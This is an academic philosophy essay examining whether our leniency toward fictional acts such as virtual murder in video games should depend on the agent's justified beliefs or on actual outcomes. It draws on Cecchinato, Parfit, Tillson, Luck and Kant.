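# Belief-relative and fact-relative accounts of the moral difference between fictional and real action

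## What is being compared and what is being judged

Most people judge harm to a character in a story or a game far more leniently than the same harm to a real person. A driver who deliberately hits and kills a pedestrian on a real street has committed murder. Few people would reproach someone who, playing alone, does the same to a pedestrian in *Grand Theft Auto*, a series of video games about crime. Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, mentions the defence that such a killing in a game is morally equivalent to taking a pawn in chess.

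The obvious explanation is that one driver killed somebody and the other did not, but the two also differed in what they believed. The murderer knew that a person stood in front of the car, and the player was sure, with good reason, that nobody did. In *Double-Standard Moralism*, Cecchinato (2023) asks whether the moral difference between fictional and real action depends on what the agent believes or on what actually happens, and calls the two answers "belief-relative" and "fact-relative". Ordinary cases make it hard to choose between them, because players are nearly always right about what they are doing. The answers give different verdicts when someone has deceived the agent, who then either hurts real people while thinking it is a game or plays a game while thinking it is real.

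### Fictional acts

A fictional act is one that someone performs within a game, a play or other make-believe and directs at characters who do not exist as persons. Philosophers have worked out one example, virtual murder, in more detail than any other. On Morgan Luck's definition, which Ryland (2019), in *Getting away with murder*, quotes and unpacks, a player commits virtual murder when he has his character kill another in circumstances that would make the character a murderer if the game's world were the actual one. The word "murder" matters here. Ryland points out that a killing in a just war, in self-defence or by accident is no more a murder inside a game than outside it, and so the proper counterpart of a virtual murder is an unjustified real killing. (A player who shoots enemy soldiers in a war game has a soldier for his counterpart, and the contrast in how people judge the two is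 much smaller.)

Luck's definition involves two agents, the character who kills and the player who directs him to. Within the story the character is a murderer, while the player has pressed buttons without harming anyone. Cecchinato makes a similar division using Tony Soprano, the violent mobster at the centre of the television series *The Sopranos*. He asks how someone who lived in Tony's world should respond to him, and how a viewer should respond, given that Tony does not exist. He calls the first perspective internal and the second external. Tony's murders are impermissible for Tony, since his world is real to him, but it may still be permissible for a viewer to root for him. Only the external question bears on whether fiction changes the morality of what actual people do.

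Games with several human players complicate the comparison. Ryland argues that a virtual murder in a large online role-playing game can wrong the player whose character is killed, if that player had no opportunity to consent. The rules may forbid the killing, for instance, or the player may be a newcomer who has not yet learned them. Such a case no longer contrasts hurting somebody with hurting nobody. Ali, in *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (2015), excludes these cases by defining a virtual act as one that a gamer performs, through her character, on a character that the computer controls. Luck excludes them by stipulation. Danaher, in *The Gamer's Dilemma*, lists the conditions in slightly modified form: the software controls the victim, who represents an adult and does not come back to life, and the player is a mentally competent adult whose character is also an adult. The victim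 must not come back to life because a figure that reappears ten seconds later has arguably not died even in the story.

Luck compares two fictional acts, virtual murder and virtual paedophilia. His puzzle, the "gamer's dilemma", is how anyone can allow the first and condemn the second when neither has a victim. Cecchinato answers it by looking at what players fantasise about. He appeals to consequences only when he compares a fictional act with a real one.

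By this definition, whether an act is fictional is a matter of fact. Someone who is certain he is firing at computer-generated figures, but is actually steering a weapon at people, is not performing a fictional act.

### Isomorphic events

A fair comparison needs two events that differ only in the relevant way. If the player runs over his pedestrian for fun and the real driver does it for an inheritance, we might judge them differently because of their motives. Cecchinato therefore compares *isomorphic* events. A fictional and a real event are isomorphic when they are exactly alike in relevant respects except that (i) one is fictional and the other real, or (ii) the agent justifiably believes this of them, or both. The events must match in what the agent does, the sort of victim and the agent's intention, but they cannot match in their results, since a death is a large part of what makes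 the real event different.

The first half is enough for ordinary games. Cecchinato adds the second for what he calls radical deception. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), Ender, a boy in military training, wins a series of battles on what he believes is a simulator, then learns that he was commanding real forces against living enemies. A second commander might give exactly the same orders knowing what they do. Both battles are real, so half (i) alone would not count the two cases as an isomorphic pair. Half (ii) does count them, so the framework can be used to ask whether a difference in belief makes a moral difference by itself.

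We can also compare Ender with another pupil who fights the same battle on a genuine simulator. The two boys hold the same belief on equally good grounds, and only the facts differ, so we need half (i) of the definition to cover this pair. The definition has to join its halves with "or" to allow both comparisons.

### Continuity and discontinuity

The terms for the wider debate come from the philosopher of art Jonathan Gilmore, who first used them for a non-moral question. In *The Epistemology of Fiction and the Question of Invariant Norms*, Gilmore (2014) asks whether the same kinds of reasons make it rational to believe something in life and to imagine it is true in a story. If so, the norms of reasoning are continuous across fiction and reality. Gilmore thinks they are not. P. G. Wodehouse's novels often feature a lord bringing up a daughter whose mother has died, and readers rightly assume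 that nobody in the house dwells on the loss, because grief would spoil the comedy. That would not be a reason to believe the same about a real widower's household.

Gilmore's later book *Apt Imaginings* (2020), on which Cecchinato builds, applies the same pair of terms to emotions, desires and moral evaluations. Normative continuity, in its moral form, is the thesis that the same moral norms apply to fictional events and to their real counterparts. An attitude towards a character would then be permissible if and only if the same attitude towards an actual counterpart were permissible. This is a severe standard for comedies such as Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which ends with nuclear weapons about to destroy mankind, because laughing at that ending would be no more permissible than laughing at the real event. Cecchinato knows of no theorist who fully accepts the thesis. The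 closest statement of it he finds is the verse in the Sermon on the Mount about committing adultery in one's heart.

Normative discontinuity is the thesis that the norms of fiction and real life differ. Gilmore defines it as the denial of continuity. Cecchinato distinguishes *strong* discontinuity, on which only real life has moral norms, from *moderate* discontinuity, on which fiction has moral norms too, but different ones.

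Ryland describes and rejects a position that is of the strong kind, at least for games. The historian Johan Huizinga wrote that play happens inside a "magic circle" whose rules temporarily replace those of ordinary life, as when rugby players may knock each other to the ground. Some writers on video games have concluded that nothing a player does inside the circle is open to moral judgement. Cecchinato defends the moderate kind. He would not condemn most virtual murder, but he would condemn a person who uses a game to live out fantasies of rape.

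Both kinds of account are about which norms apply, not how people react. The fact that audiences laugh at *Dr. Strangelove* does not by itself show that it is permissible to laugh. Cecchinato takes this distinction from Gilmore and uses it to criticize several existing accounts, including part of Gilmore's own. He thinks they explain the psychology of the double standard without justifying it. His own justification is that fictional acts do not have the consequences that their real counterparts would have.

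The choice between belief and fact arises for both the strong and the moderate version. Even if games are entirely exempt from morality, we still have to decide whether the exemption covers a person who is playing a game or a person who has good reason to think they are playing one.

### Three senses of "wrong"

The terms for this choice come from the seventh chapter of *On What Matters* (2011), by the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. He thought that when people act in ignorance or on false beliefs, as they often do, "wrong" has several senses, and he defined each in terms of the ordinary one. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine reports his definitions as follows. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense when it would be wrong if the agent's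 beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

Suppose, for example, that a doctor has read every trial of a drug, all of which showed it to be safe, and prescribes it. Her patient has a condition that no one could have detected, and the drug kills him. Her act was wrong in the fact-relative sense, because a doctor who knew all the facts would have had to withhold the drug. It was not wrong in the belief-relative sense, because she believed the drug was safe, or in the evidence-relative sense, because the evidence supported her belief.

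The doctor's beliefs conflict with the evidence if the trials show that the drug is dangerous but she ignores them and remains convinced that it will cure the patient. If she gives him the drug and he dies, her act is wrong relative to the evidence as well as the facts, though still not relative to her beliefs.

Both versions resemble cases of Parfit's own. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011), a commentary on the chapter, discusses six of them, and the last two matter most for games. In the fifth, a doctor gives a treatment that he justifiably believes will save the patient, but it kills the patient. In the sixth, he justifiably believes the treatment will kill the patient, but it saves the patient's life. Ender is like the doctor in the fifth case, with a game controller in place of the treatment. The doctor in the sixth is like someone who uses a controller to fire at what he has every reason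 to think are people, when they are only pixels.

Philosophers can dispute whether "wrong" has three senses or one sense that speakers apply to different bodies of information. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine explores the second idea, on which one would ask whether an act was wrong "given only" what the agent believed, or "given only" her evidence. But what a promise requires of someone depends on whether she made it freely or under duress, so there is no answer to what she ought to do given only that she promised. The essay concludes that none of the options it considers is satisfactory. This difficulty is about how to phrase the questions, and whether the doctor acted wrongly judged by the facts is still a separate question, with a different answer, from whether she acted wrongly judged by her own beliefs.

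Cecchinato's labels do not quite match Parfit's. Cecchinato defines the belief-relative view in terms of *justified* beliefs, because ordinary players have good reason to think their victims are unreal. When a belief is justified, the evidence supports it, so Parfit's belief-relative and evidence-relative senses give the same verdict. They give different verdicts in Cecchinato's example of Albert, who enjoys killing video game characters and believes, because of a conspiracy theory with no evidence behind it, that they are sentient persons. Albert acts wrongly relative to his beliefs, but not relative to the evidence or the facts. Cecchinato still considers him blameworthy and accepts that unjustified beliefs might matter too, but the official definition of the belief-relative view does not cover Albert's case.

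### Four things to judge

Parfit's senses apply to acts, but people also judge agents, responses and states of affairs. They may ask whether an act is permissible, or how blameworthy the agent is for doing it. A response is an emotion or attitude, which may be the agent's own (a player's enjoyment, Ender's guilt when he learns the truth) or an onlooker's (laughter in the cinema, indignation at a crime). Judging the resulting state of affairs means asking how bad it is that this happened, regardless of who brought it about or what they believed or intended.

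These four can differ widely, as the case of the careful doctor shows. Her patient's death is as bad as if a poisoner had caused it, but she does not deserve blame. Her act was permissible on the evidence but impermissible on the facts. How she should respond is the hardest of the four to settle. Indifference would be shocking and horror seems right, but guilt seems mistaken if it implies that she is at fault.

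Cecchinato claims a double standard for acts, responses and states of affairs, but he does not explain it the same way for each. For responses, he thinks the choice between belief and fact depends on whether there is moral luck, that is, whether factors outside a person's control can affect how others ought to judge that person. For states of affairs, he thinks the facts decide whether or not there is moral luck. One can consistently hold that blame depends on what the agent believed and that badness depends on the outcome. So someone who argues that a deceived player deserves less blame because nobody got hurt is drawing a conclusion about the agent's blameworthiness from the badness of the outcome, and needs a premise to connect them.

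Cecchinato makes a similar but smaller move. The principle about luck that he discusses concerns blameworthiness, but he draws from it a conclusion about which responses are appropriate. This inference needs little further argument when the response is an onlooker's blame, but more when it is the agent's own feelings, as the doctor's horror suggests.

### Where the two views can disagree

Each view amounts to a rule for choosing between two moral standards, one for real acts and a more lenient one for fictional acts. On the belief-relative view, the choice depends only on what the agent justifiably believes about the results, while on the fact-relative view it depends only on the actual results. There are four cases, because either of the two possible beliefs can occur with either of the two possible facts.

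| | In fact real: people come to harm | In fact fictional: no one does |
|---|---|---|
| **Justifiably believed real** | Ordinary killing. Both views apply the standard for real acts. | Fiction taken for reality. Belief-relative view: standard for real acts. Fact-relative view: standard for fictional acts. |
| **Justifiably believed fictional** | Real harm taken for fiction. Belief-relative view: standard for fictional acts. Fact-relative view: standard for real acts. | Ordinary play. Both views apply the standard for fictional acts. |

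In ordinary killing and ordinary play the belief is true. A rule that looks to the belief and a rule that looks to the fact then have the same input, and they cannot select different standards. It follows that no amount of reflection on normal gaming will favour one view over the other, and that any disagreement in their verdicts has to appear in the two cases of deception. (The rows leave some people out. A player who thinks there is one chance in ten that the targets are real has neither belief, and Albert's belief has no justification.)

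When two agents believe the same thing but cause different kinds of result, they differ morally only on the fact-relative view. When they cause the same kind of result but have different beliefs, they differ only on the belief-relative view. The most awkward comparison is between Ender, who is deceived into believing that his real killing is a game, and a player who is deceived into believing that his game kills real people. The belief-relative view is harsher on the player, while the fact-relative view is harsher on Ender.

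That last verdict depends on taking the fact-relative view strictly, so that only the outcome counts. Few people would judge Ender as they judge a deliberate killer, and Cecchinato's wording does not require this. He illustrates the view by comparing people who share a belief and an intention. On this view, those who succeed in doing harm deserve more blame than those who fail by chance. A defender could accept this and add that belief also matters. She would then blame Ender more than the pupil on the real simulator and less than the commander who knew, but she could not determine from the view alone whether Ender or the deceived player had done worse.

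## Why fictional acts are judged more leniently: the argument from consequences

### Explaining leniency and justifying it

What justifies our leniency towards fictional acts determines whether that leniency should follow the agent's beliefs or the facts. Philosophers have more often explained why we are lenient than argued that we should be. Cecchinato argues that none of the accounts by Shaun Nichols, Jonathan Gilmore and Gregory Currie shows that we are morally right to be lenient.

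Nichols uses the term "discrepant affects" for cases in which people feel one way about an event in a story and quite another way about the same event in life, as when they laugh at the end of *Dr. Strangelove*. He explains them by a difference in desires. We badly want mankind to survive, but we have no such desire about the population of a black comedy, and so its destruction can amuse us. This may well be true. But Cecchinato asks whether we *ought* to care less about fictional people, and a description of what we do care about cannot tell us. Someone who shrugs at a famine abroad could explain himself in the same way, by saying that he has no strong desire for foreigners to survive, and nobody would accept that as an excuse. (Cecchinato grants that Nichols was defending a theory of the imagination and had not set out to answer the moral question.)

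Gilmore's explanation, in *Apt Imaginings*, is that audiences take on a character's point of view. When we imagine a character, we normally quarantine their values from our own. We can work out how Tony Soprano sees a rival, for example, without seeing the rival that way ourselves. Gilmore thinks fiction regularly breaches this quarantine, so that viewers temporarily adopt Tony's outlook. Cecchinato replies that perhaps they should not let this happen. If taking on a murderer's outlook is wrong in itself, viewers should switch off *The Sopranos*, and explaining how they come to adopt that outlook does not make it more acceptable.

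Gilmore (2022), in *Reply to Abell's and Currie's comments on Gilmore's Apt Imaginings*, argues that the reasons that can justify a response to something imagined depend on what the imagining is for. Someone who imagines the results of two options in order to choose between them should respond to their actual merits, but someone reading a novel for pleasure and absorption need not. At the start of *Crime and Punishment*, for example, Dostoevsky makes his protagonist handsome and the old pawnbroker shrivelled and spiteful-looking, and readers side with the young man because of a common bias towards attractive people. That response is correct in a novel, although good looks would be no reason to side with a real man. Gilmore's claim is about which responses are fitting or rational, and a response that suits the purpose of reading novels can still be morally objectionable. Cecchinato finds Gilmore's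 arguments about non-moral norms compelling and thinks that only the moral case still lacks a justification.

Currie argues that artefacts have intended functions, and that someone who uses a laptop as a pillow will not get the most out of it. If an author has written a story to produce a certain emotion, then the proper way to respond is to feel it. Cecchinato considers extending this account from emotions to moral responses, so that sympathy for Tony would be permissible because the makers of the series designed it to produce sympathy. He thinks the extension fails because an intended use can be wicked. Nobody should use a torture machine for its intended purpose, for example. He also mentions *Rape Day*, an unreleased 2019 game that rewards players for sexual violence. Disgust is the right response to the game, even though its developer did not intend it.

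### The case for a single standard

Perhaps nobody has justified the double standard because it is unjustified. One argument for continuity starts from fantasies most people condemn. Berys Gaut, a philosopher of art, describes a man who is constantly absorbed in fantasies of rape but would never commit rape, and holds that he is still blameworthy. The real act is also wrong. On this argument, if an imagined act and its real counterpart are both wrong, the same norms must make them wrong, so at least some norms apply to both fiction and reality.

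Cecchinato argues that a fictional act and its real counterpart can receive the same verdict without falling under the same norms. Virtual child abuse, for example, may be wrong because it damages the player's character or makes him more likely to abuse a real child. Real abuse would be wrong even if it did neither, because it harms a child. Gaut himself told Cecchinato that he does not accept continuity. He thinks the fantasist in his example does something wrong, but not for the same reasons as a rapist or to the same extent.

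The two sets of reasons may still overlap. If damage to character counts against the fantasy, it presumably counts against the crime as well. But continuity requires the norms to match in all relevant respects, so one weighty reason that applies only to the crime, the harm to the victim, is enough to refute it.

Kendall Walton, known for treating fiction as make-believe, gives a different reason for thinking that morality carries over into fiction. He judges characters by the standards he uses in real life, and an author who thought genocide acceptable would not persuade him that it was acceptable in her novel. Readers who readily imagine dragons often resist imagining that a cruel act is right, a reaction philosophers call "imaginative resistance". Walton doubts that fictional worlds can differ morally from the real one.

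Cecchinato answers that Walton takes the internal perspective and judges what characters do to one another. A viewer who roots for Tony can agree with all these judgements and never think that Tony is a good man. But whether it is permissible for the viewer to root for him is an external question, so Walton may be right about characters without anything following about audiences.

Cecchinato also objects that if real and fictional killings had the same moral standing, as continuity implies, then Ender's discovery that his battles were real should make no difference to how he views what he did, but it obviously should. Ender learns that his acts had results he did not know about, and Cecchinato takes this as the clue to what separates fiction from life.

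### The outcome-based argument

He sets out his own justification as an argument with three premises (P1 to P3) and two conclusions (C1 and C2):

- **P1.** Ordinary fictional events have real consequences largely different from those their isomorphic real counterparts would have.
- **P2.** When the real consequences of two isomorphic events largely differ, so does their moral significance.
- **C1.** So ordinary fictional events differ in moral significance from isomorphic real events.
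- **P3.** When two kinds of event differ in moral significance, we are justified in having double standards for them.
- **C2.** So we are justified in having double standards for ordinary fictional events and isomorphic real ones.

P1 does not say that games have no effects on the real world. Cecchinato cites experiments suggesting that people who play a superhero in a virtual setting are likely to behave more helpfully afterwards, and that playing a villain can have the opposite effect. Tillson (2018), in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, cites a review for the American Psychological Association that found consistent adverse effects of violent games on social and cognitive behaviour. The reviewers did not find enough studies on whether the games lead to actual violence, and they found no support for the theory that players work off their aggression. Even on the gloomiest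 reading of these findings, P1 looks safe. It compares one virtual killing with one real killing, and only the second leaves a corpse. (Small effects on millions of players could add up to serious harm. That might be a reason to regulate games, but it would not make the consequences of a single virtual killing resemble those of a murder.)

In defence of P1, Cecchinato says that games cause no direct harm and kill no one, and that a real killer has a far more tarnished character than any ordinary gamer. The first two are differences in outcome but the third, oddly, is not obviously one. A murderer's character is bad because he was willing to kill someone, and it would be just as bad if his gun had jammed. The difference in character depends on what the agent believed and intended.

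P2 requires only that consequences matter morally to some extent, so it does not commit Cecchinato to consequentialism, on which only consequences matter. He quotes John Rawls's remark that an ethical doctrine that ignored consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy". The premise does need a small repair, because two events might have very different consequences that are of no moral interest, such as different effects on next month's weather. It should be limited to consequences of moral interest, which clearly include a death.

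A harder problem is what "moral significance" means. If it means how bad the resulting state of affairs is, then P2 is difficult to deny. If it means how much blame the agent deserves, many philosophers would deny P2, because they think two people with the same beliefs and intentions are equally to blame even if only one happens to do harm. Cecchinato wants his conclusion to cover acts and responses as well as states of affairs, so he cannot rely on the first reading alone.

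P3 infers a difference in standards from a difference in significance, but we can judge two acts differently by the same standard. Stealing a loaf from a rich man is less serious than stealing one from a starving man, and a single standard that takes account of how much the theft hurts is enough to explain why. A defender of continuity could likewise argue that a single norm against harming people rules out murder but not virtual murder, in which there are no people to harm. This complements Cecchinato's earlier point that the same verdict can rest on different norms.

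There is a parallel objection in the debate about emotions. As Gilmore reports, the philosopher Moonyoung Song holds that the same kind of reason justifies emotions in fiction and in life, and that only the facts that count as instances of it differ. Gilmore replies that this is still discontinuity, because facts that justify an emotion towards a fiction would not justify it if they were real. Cecchinato could make a similar reply. He defines his view as the claim that two isomorphic events can require different moral responses, which is true whether we count one norm or several. His conclusion therefore survives, although "double standards" suggests more than he has shown. Describing the difference in terms of a single norm also has an advantage, because we then have to ask whether the norm forbids acts that harm people or acts that the agent has reason to think will harm people.

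Even if all the premises are true, they explain only why the real act is worse. Cecchinato admits that someone could use the same difference in consequences to argue that fiction has no moral norms. To defend moderate discontinuity, he needs a separate reason for condemning some fictional acts.

### Wrongs without victims

Tillson offers such a reason, but accepting it means condemning much more than Cecchinato wants to. He argues that simulating a wrong is itself a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. By "simulating" he means choosing a character's actions through some interactive system, as players do and film viewers do not. The objection holds whatever the player's motives and whether or not the game affects him, and it would apply even to the last person on earth.

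Tillson imagines a "Devious Super Geek", a brilliant programmer who builds detailed virtual models of you and your classmates and simulates doing serious wrongs to all of you, without your ever finding out. Tillson thinks you would still have grounds for anger, because the programmer has treated you with disrespect, much as people do when they ridicule someone behind his back. He then removes the personal elements one at a time. Two such programmers might swap programs, so that each simulates wrongs to the other's classmates. A third might model real people he has never met, and a fourth might invent his victims but make them members of real groups, such as the homeless or immigrants. Tillson finds all of this objectionable, and concludes that the simulated victim need not be an actual individual, only a member of a category whose actual members matter morally. Humanity is such a category,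 so virtual murder is disrespectful to people in general.

He accepts the surprising result that it is *pro tanto* wrong to simulate killing even zombies and aliens, because they would probably be sentient or able to act for reasons if they existed. He also accepts that a game about shooting German soldiers in the Second World War is suspect, because the need to free occupied Europe justified the real killings and the player has no such need. The player's enjoyment does not outweigh the wrong, though the needs of military and police training do.

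The early cases are convincing, but largely because the programmer has picked out real people. Someone who mocks you behind your back is still mocking you. It is much less clear that a player who shoots an invented gangster has insulted anybody, and Tillson's chain of cases extends the idea of insult a long way. He argues that most of us see nothing wrong because we have grown up surrounded by simulated violence, which has "inoculated" us. But he concedes that his opponents can explain away intuitions too, by saying that we condemn virtual child abuse only because of a taboo, or because we are too squeamish to keep simulation and reality apart. These explanations alone do not settle who is mistaken.

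If Tillson is right, consequences are not the only thing that matters about a fictional act, but this does not undermine the outcome-based argument. Real murder is presumably at least as disrespectful as virtual murder, so disrespect cannot explain why real murder is so much worse. To explain that, Tillson too would have to cite the victim's death, or at least the killer's belief that someone would die.

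His argument is also an answer to the gamer's dilemma. Tillson presents it, following a later formulation by Luck, as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. A player who commits virtual murder does nothing wrong.
2. Virtual child abuse does not differ from virtual murder in any way that matters here.
3. A player who commits virtual child abuse does something wrong.

Tillson rejects the first claim, while Cecchinato rejects the second and locates the difference in what players typically fantasise about. On his definition, you fantasise about something when you imagine it actively and at length, in the context of your own life, and with desire or approval. People who kill in a game don't normally fantasise about murder, because they are following a character's life and not thinking of murder as something they might do themselves. But it is hard to see why anyone would play a game of sexual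 abuse except to fantasise about it.

On this view, the player's state of mind is what matters, so there can be exceptions in both directions. Cecchinato thinks that a psychologist who commits virtual sexual offences purely to study such games does nothing particularly wrong. By contrast, a player who uses virtual murders to feed his own fantasies of killing, an example from *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, does something wrong. Cecchinato uses the same pair against Ramirez's view, in *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma* (2020), that the important thing is whether a simulation's structure makes the experience "virtually real". Our opinion of the two players would not change if the murderous fantasist's game had crude graphics and the psychologist's was very realistic.

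Cecchinato lists several possible reasons why such fantasies are wrong and does not choose between them. They might make a real crime more likely, although he regards the evidence on violent fiction as inconclusive. They might also spoil the fantasist's own life, express an immoral attitude towards women, or cultivate desires that it is wrong to cultivate. The first two reasons concern consequences and the others do not. He therefore bases his double standard on the difference in consequences when explaining why real wrongs are worse than fictional ones, but mainly on the player's mind when separating acceptable fictions from unacceptable ones.

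This answer depends on a guess about why people play. If some people play a game of sexual abuse out of boredom or to shock their friends, they are not fantasising in Cecchinato's sense, and he has to find another objection to them or excuse them, which many people would not want to do.

Other philosophers have looked for the difference in the wrongs themselves. *The Grave Resolution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (Luck, 2022) treats the dilemma as one instance of a wider puzzle about treating wrongdoing lightly, which also arises for jokes and films. According to *Crossing the Fictional Line* (Montefiore and Formosa, 2023), Luck's solution is that some wrongs are too grave to treat lightly. On this account, rape and child abuse are graver than murder in the relevant way because they are also instances of oppression, the systematic denial of justice over a long period, while murder typically is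 not. A wrong can also be too grave because it happened too recently or because the depiction is too close to reality.

Montefiore and Formosa do not think graveness matches our intuitions closely enough. Many people accept games in which players torture and dismember characters for a competitive advantage, but would object to one in which the player repeatedly and mildly mocks a disabled child to impress his friends, though nobody believes the mockery is the graver wrong. Nor do criminal codes usually punish sexual offences more severely than murder. Montefiore and Formosa also deny that lightness is the problem, since a game that took child abuse seriously in order to please paedophiles might be worse than a flippant one. They suggest that conventions and aesthetic norms may account for much of what Luck and others have tried to explain morally. If so, the line people draw between acceptable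 and unacceptable fictions is partly not a moral one.

In *Ludic resistance*, Rouillé (2024) adapts the imaginative resistance that Walton discussed to games, where the player has to act as well as imagine. His later talk, *In short, the gamer's always to blame* (2025), borrows the idea that a game designer gives players a temporary agency, a set of aims and abilities to take on while they play. If the designer invites players to take on a morally deviant agency and nothing else in the game qualifies the invitation, Rouillé faults the design and resists blaming the gamer. This fits Cecchinato's psychologist well, because he can be blameless while the game he studies is vile, but it fits the murderous fantasist badly, because he could misuse an ordinary game.

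These proposals all concern which fictional acts are wrong. None gives a reason to doubt that the real counterparts are much worse, a difference Cecchinato explains by consequences.

### The Voodoo Video Game

To support that explanation, Cecchinato describes a thought experiment. An evil scientist creates a planet full of people and makes their lives mirror the events of a popular violent video game. Whenever a character dies in the game, a person on the planet dies. She shows the planet to the whole world, so players have to decide what to do about it.

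The characters in the Voodoo Video Game are still fictional, and its design still encourages players to attack them. But most people would agree that players should now stop killing the characters and should despise anyone who carries on. Players also ought to save a character when they can do so with little effort or risk. In an ordinary game nobody has to rescue anyone, and a person who keeps failing missions because he stops to save characters is, if anything, playing badly.

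Cecchinato concludes that a game with the consequences of real life is subject to the morality of real life, and hence that ordinary games are judged more leniently because they lack those consequences. He answers the objection that the scientist, rather than the players, does the killing by suggesting that we could replace her with a technology that is not an agent.

The example is evidence against some rival explanations. If an act were exempt from ordinary morality simply because it took place in a game, or because the designers intended players to enjoy it, killing in the Voodoo Video Game would be exempt too. But we cannot tell from the example whether the leniency depends on the facts or on the agent's beliefs. Cecchinato argues that the game differs from ordinary fiction only in its outcomes, so the outcomes must explain why our verdict changes. However, the players' beliefs change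 too. Before the scientist's announcement they justifiably believed that nobody would get hurt, and now they know that people will. On the fact-relative view, they must stop because their play kills people, whereas on the belief-relative view, they must stop because they have good reason to believe that it does.

The announcement thus takes players straight from ordinary play to something like ordinary killing, and the two views give the same verdict on both. Their verdicts would differ if the scientist kept her planet secret, or if she announced a planet she had never built.

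### Real and expected consequences

The argument itself has the same ambiguity. P1 and P2 both refer to *real* consequences, which suggests the fact-relative view. But after a reviewer pointed out that consequences explain nothing about right and wrong on some versions of Kantian ethics, Cecchinato added a footnote to P2 restricting the argument to moral theories that give at least some weight to an act's *expected* outcome. The expected outcome depends on how likely the possible results are, given the evidence, while the real outcome is what actually happens.

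Some theories give weight to expected outcomes but not to real ones. They satisfy the footnote but do not support P2. Suppose two people each press a button, with the same excellent evidence that it is disconnected. One button does nothing and the other sets off a bomb. The real consequences are very different, but the expected consequences are identical, so on these theories there is no moral difference between the two acts.

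Cecchinato could remove the mismatch by restricting the argument to theories that give weight to what actually happens, leaving the premises as they are. Or he could keep the footnote and replace "real" with "expected" in the premises. P1 would still be true, since an ordinary player has every reason to expect that nobody will get hurt. Both versions lead to C2, because in ordinary play the expected and the real consequences are the same.

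He comes close to the second version when he says that children play at war because they believe that no one is harmed. But he offers this belief as their motive, and by the test he applied to Nichols and Gilmore, a motive alone is not a justification. If the belief also justifies the game, it would do so equally if one of the toy guns were loaded and the children had no way of knowing. But if the game is justified because nobody gets hurt, it may lose its justification in that case.

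## The belief-relative view and the argument from control

On the belief-relative view, we should judge a child who has no way of knowing that her toy gun is loaded like any other child playing at war, even if she kills somebody. Cecchinato defines *belief-relative discontinuity* as the claim that it is appropriate to judge acts the agent takes to be fictional differently from acts the agent takes to be real, because the agent has different justified beliefs about their results, whatever the actual outcome.

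The relevant beliefs are about an act's results, so informed players of the Voodoo Video Game are judged by the standard for real acts even though they know its characters are fictional. The definition also allows things other than belief to matter. For example, two people may both believe they are shooting at a real person, but one may be acting in self-defense and the other for money.

We often judge people by what they believed. Alvarez and Littlejohn begin *When Ignorance is No Excuse* with someone we should excuse for putting sugar in a cup of tea because they didn't know that it contained arsenic. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes the opposite case, in which someone takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for his own amusement, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. He has saved the child's life, but he still deserves criticism for his selfishness.

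It is easier to explain why a false belief can excuse an agent than why it can make him blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, a common first requirement for blame is that the agent is aware of the action under an appropriate description. For example, a man who presses a button must know that he is starting a treadmill with a woman standing on it. Ender knew that he was giving orders on a console, but not that he was killing anyone. A requirement of this kind can only rule out blame, so it gives no reason to blame someone who falsely believes that he is killing people. The belief-relative view needs another argument for that.

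### From control to equal blame

The argument has three steps:

1. How blameworthy someone is cannot depend on factors outside that person's control.
2. When an agent justifiably believes that an act is real, whether it is in fact real can lie outside the agent's control. The same goes for an act that the agent justifiably believes to be fictional.
3. So two agents with the same intention, and equally good grounds for their beliefs, are equally blameworthy even if one act is real and the other fictional.

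The first step is the control principle. Cecchinato supports it with a case in which two people intend to harm an innocent person and have equally good reason to expect success. If one fails by chance, many of us think he is no less to blame than the one who succeeds.

The conclusion implies that a deceived player who thinks he is killing real people is as blameworthy as an ordinary murderer, and that Ender is as blameworthy as the pupil who fights the same battle on a genuine simulator. It does not imply that the murderer is more blameworthy than the pupil. Cecchinato infers from the control principle that Ender is not blameworthy, but that inference also requires the assumption that ordinary play is innocent.

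Almost everybody accepts at least that ordinary killing is more blameworthy than ordinary play, and that is enough to complete the argument. If K stands for the blame an ordinary killer deserves, P for the ordinary player's, D for the deceived player's and E for Ender's, then

D = K > P = E.

The control principle supplies the two equalities and common opinion supplies the inequality. The killer and the deceived player have different results but the same belief, and so do Ender and the ordinary player. What separates the first pair from the second is what they believe, together with the intentions that depend on it. (Someone who is sure that nobody is there cannot intend to kill anybody.)

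### Kant and the control principle

Cecchinato attributes the principle to Immanuel Kant. Near the beginning of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant claims that a good will is good because of what it wills, not because of what it accomplishes. Even if misfortune prevented it from achieving anything, he writes, "like a jewel, it would still shine by its own light". Thomas Nagel quoted this passage at the start of "Moral Luck" (1979) and added that Kant would presumably have said the same about a bad will. Many philosophers have since treated Kant as the great opponent of moral luck.

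The passage does not establish the first step, because it is about how good a will is, while the step is about how much blame a person deserves. Hartman, in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*, argues that Kant probably distinguished the two. Kant thought that someone who does her duty out of sympathy deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem, so praise seems to depend on something other than the worth of the will. The passage also concerns only good wills. On the reading in *The Good Will*, a good will stays good even when it leads to unwanted bad results. A well-meaning person in Ender's position would therefore still have a good will, but the passage does not apply to a player who hopes he is killing people.

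In other works Kant holds people responsible for results they could not have foreseen. Hartman discusses Kant's example of a servant who, on his master's orders, tells a caller that the master is not at home. The master slips away and commits a serious crime, which the guard sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant thinks the servant shares the guilt because the crime was one of the results of his lie. His general rule is that the bad results of a wrongful act count against the agent, while the results of doing exactly what one owes do not count either way. By this rule, a person who unknowingly killed people while playing a game would be responsible for their deaths if the game was wrong to play for some other reason. If the game was innocent, the deaths would not be the results of a wrongful act.

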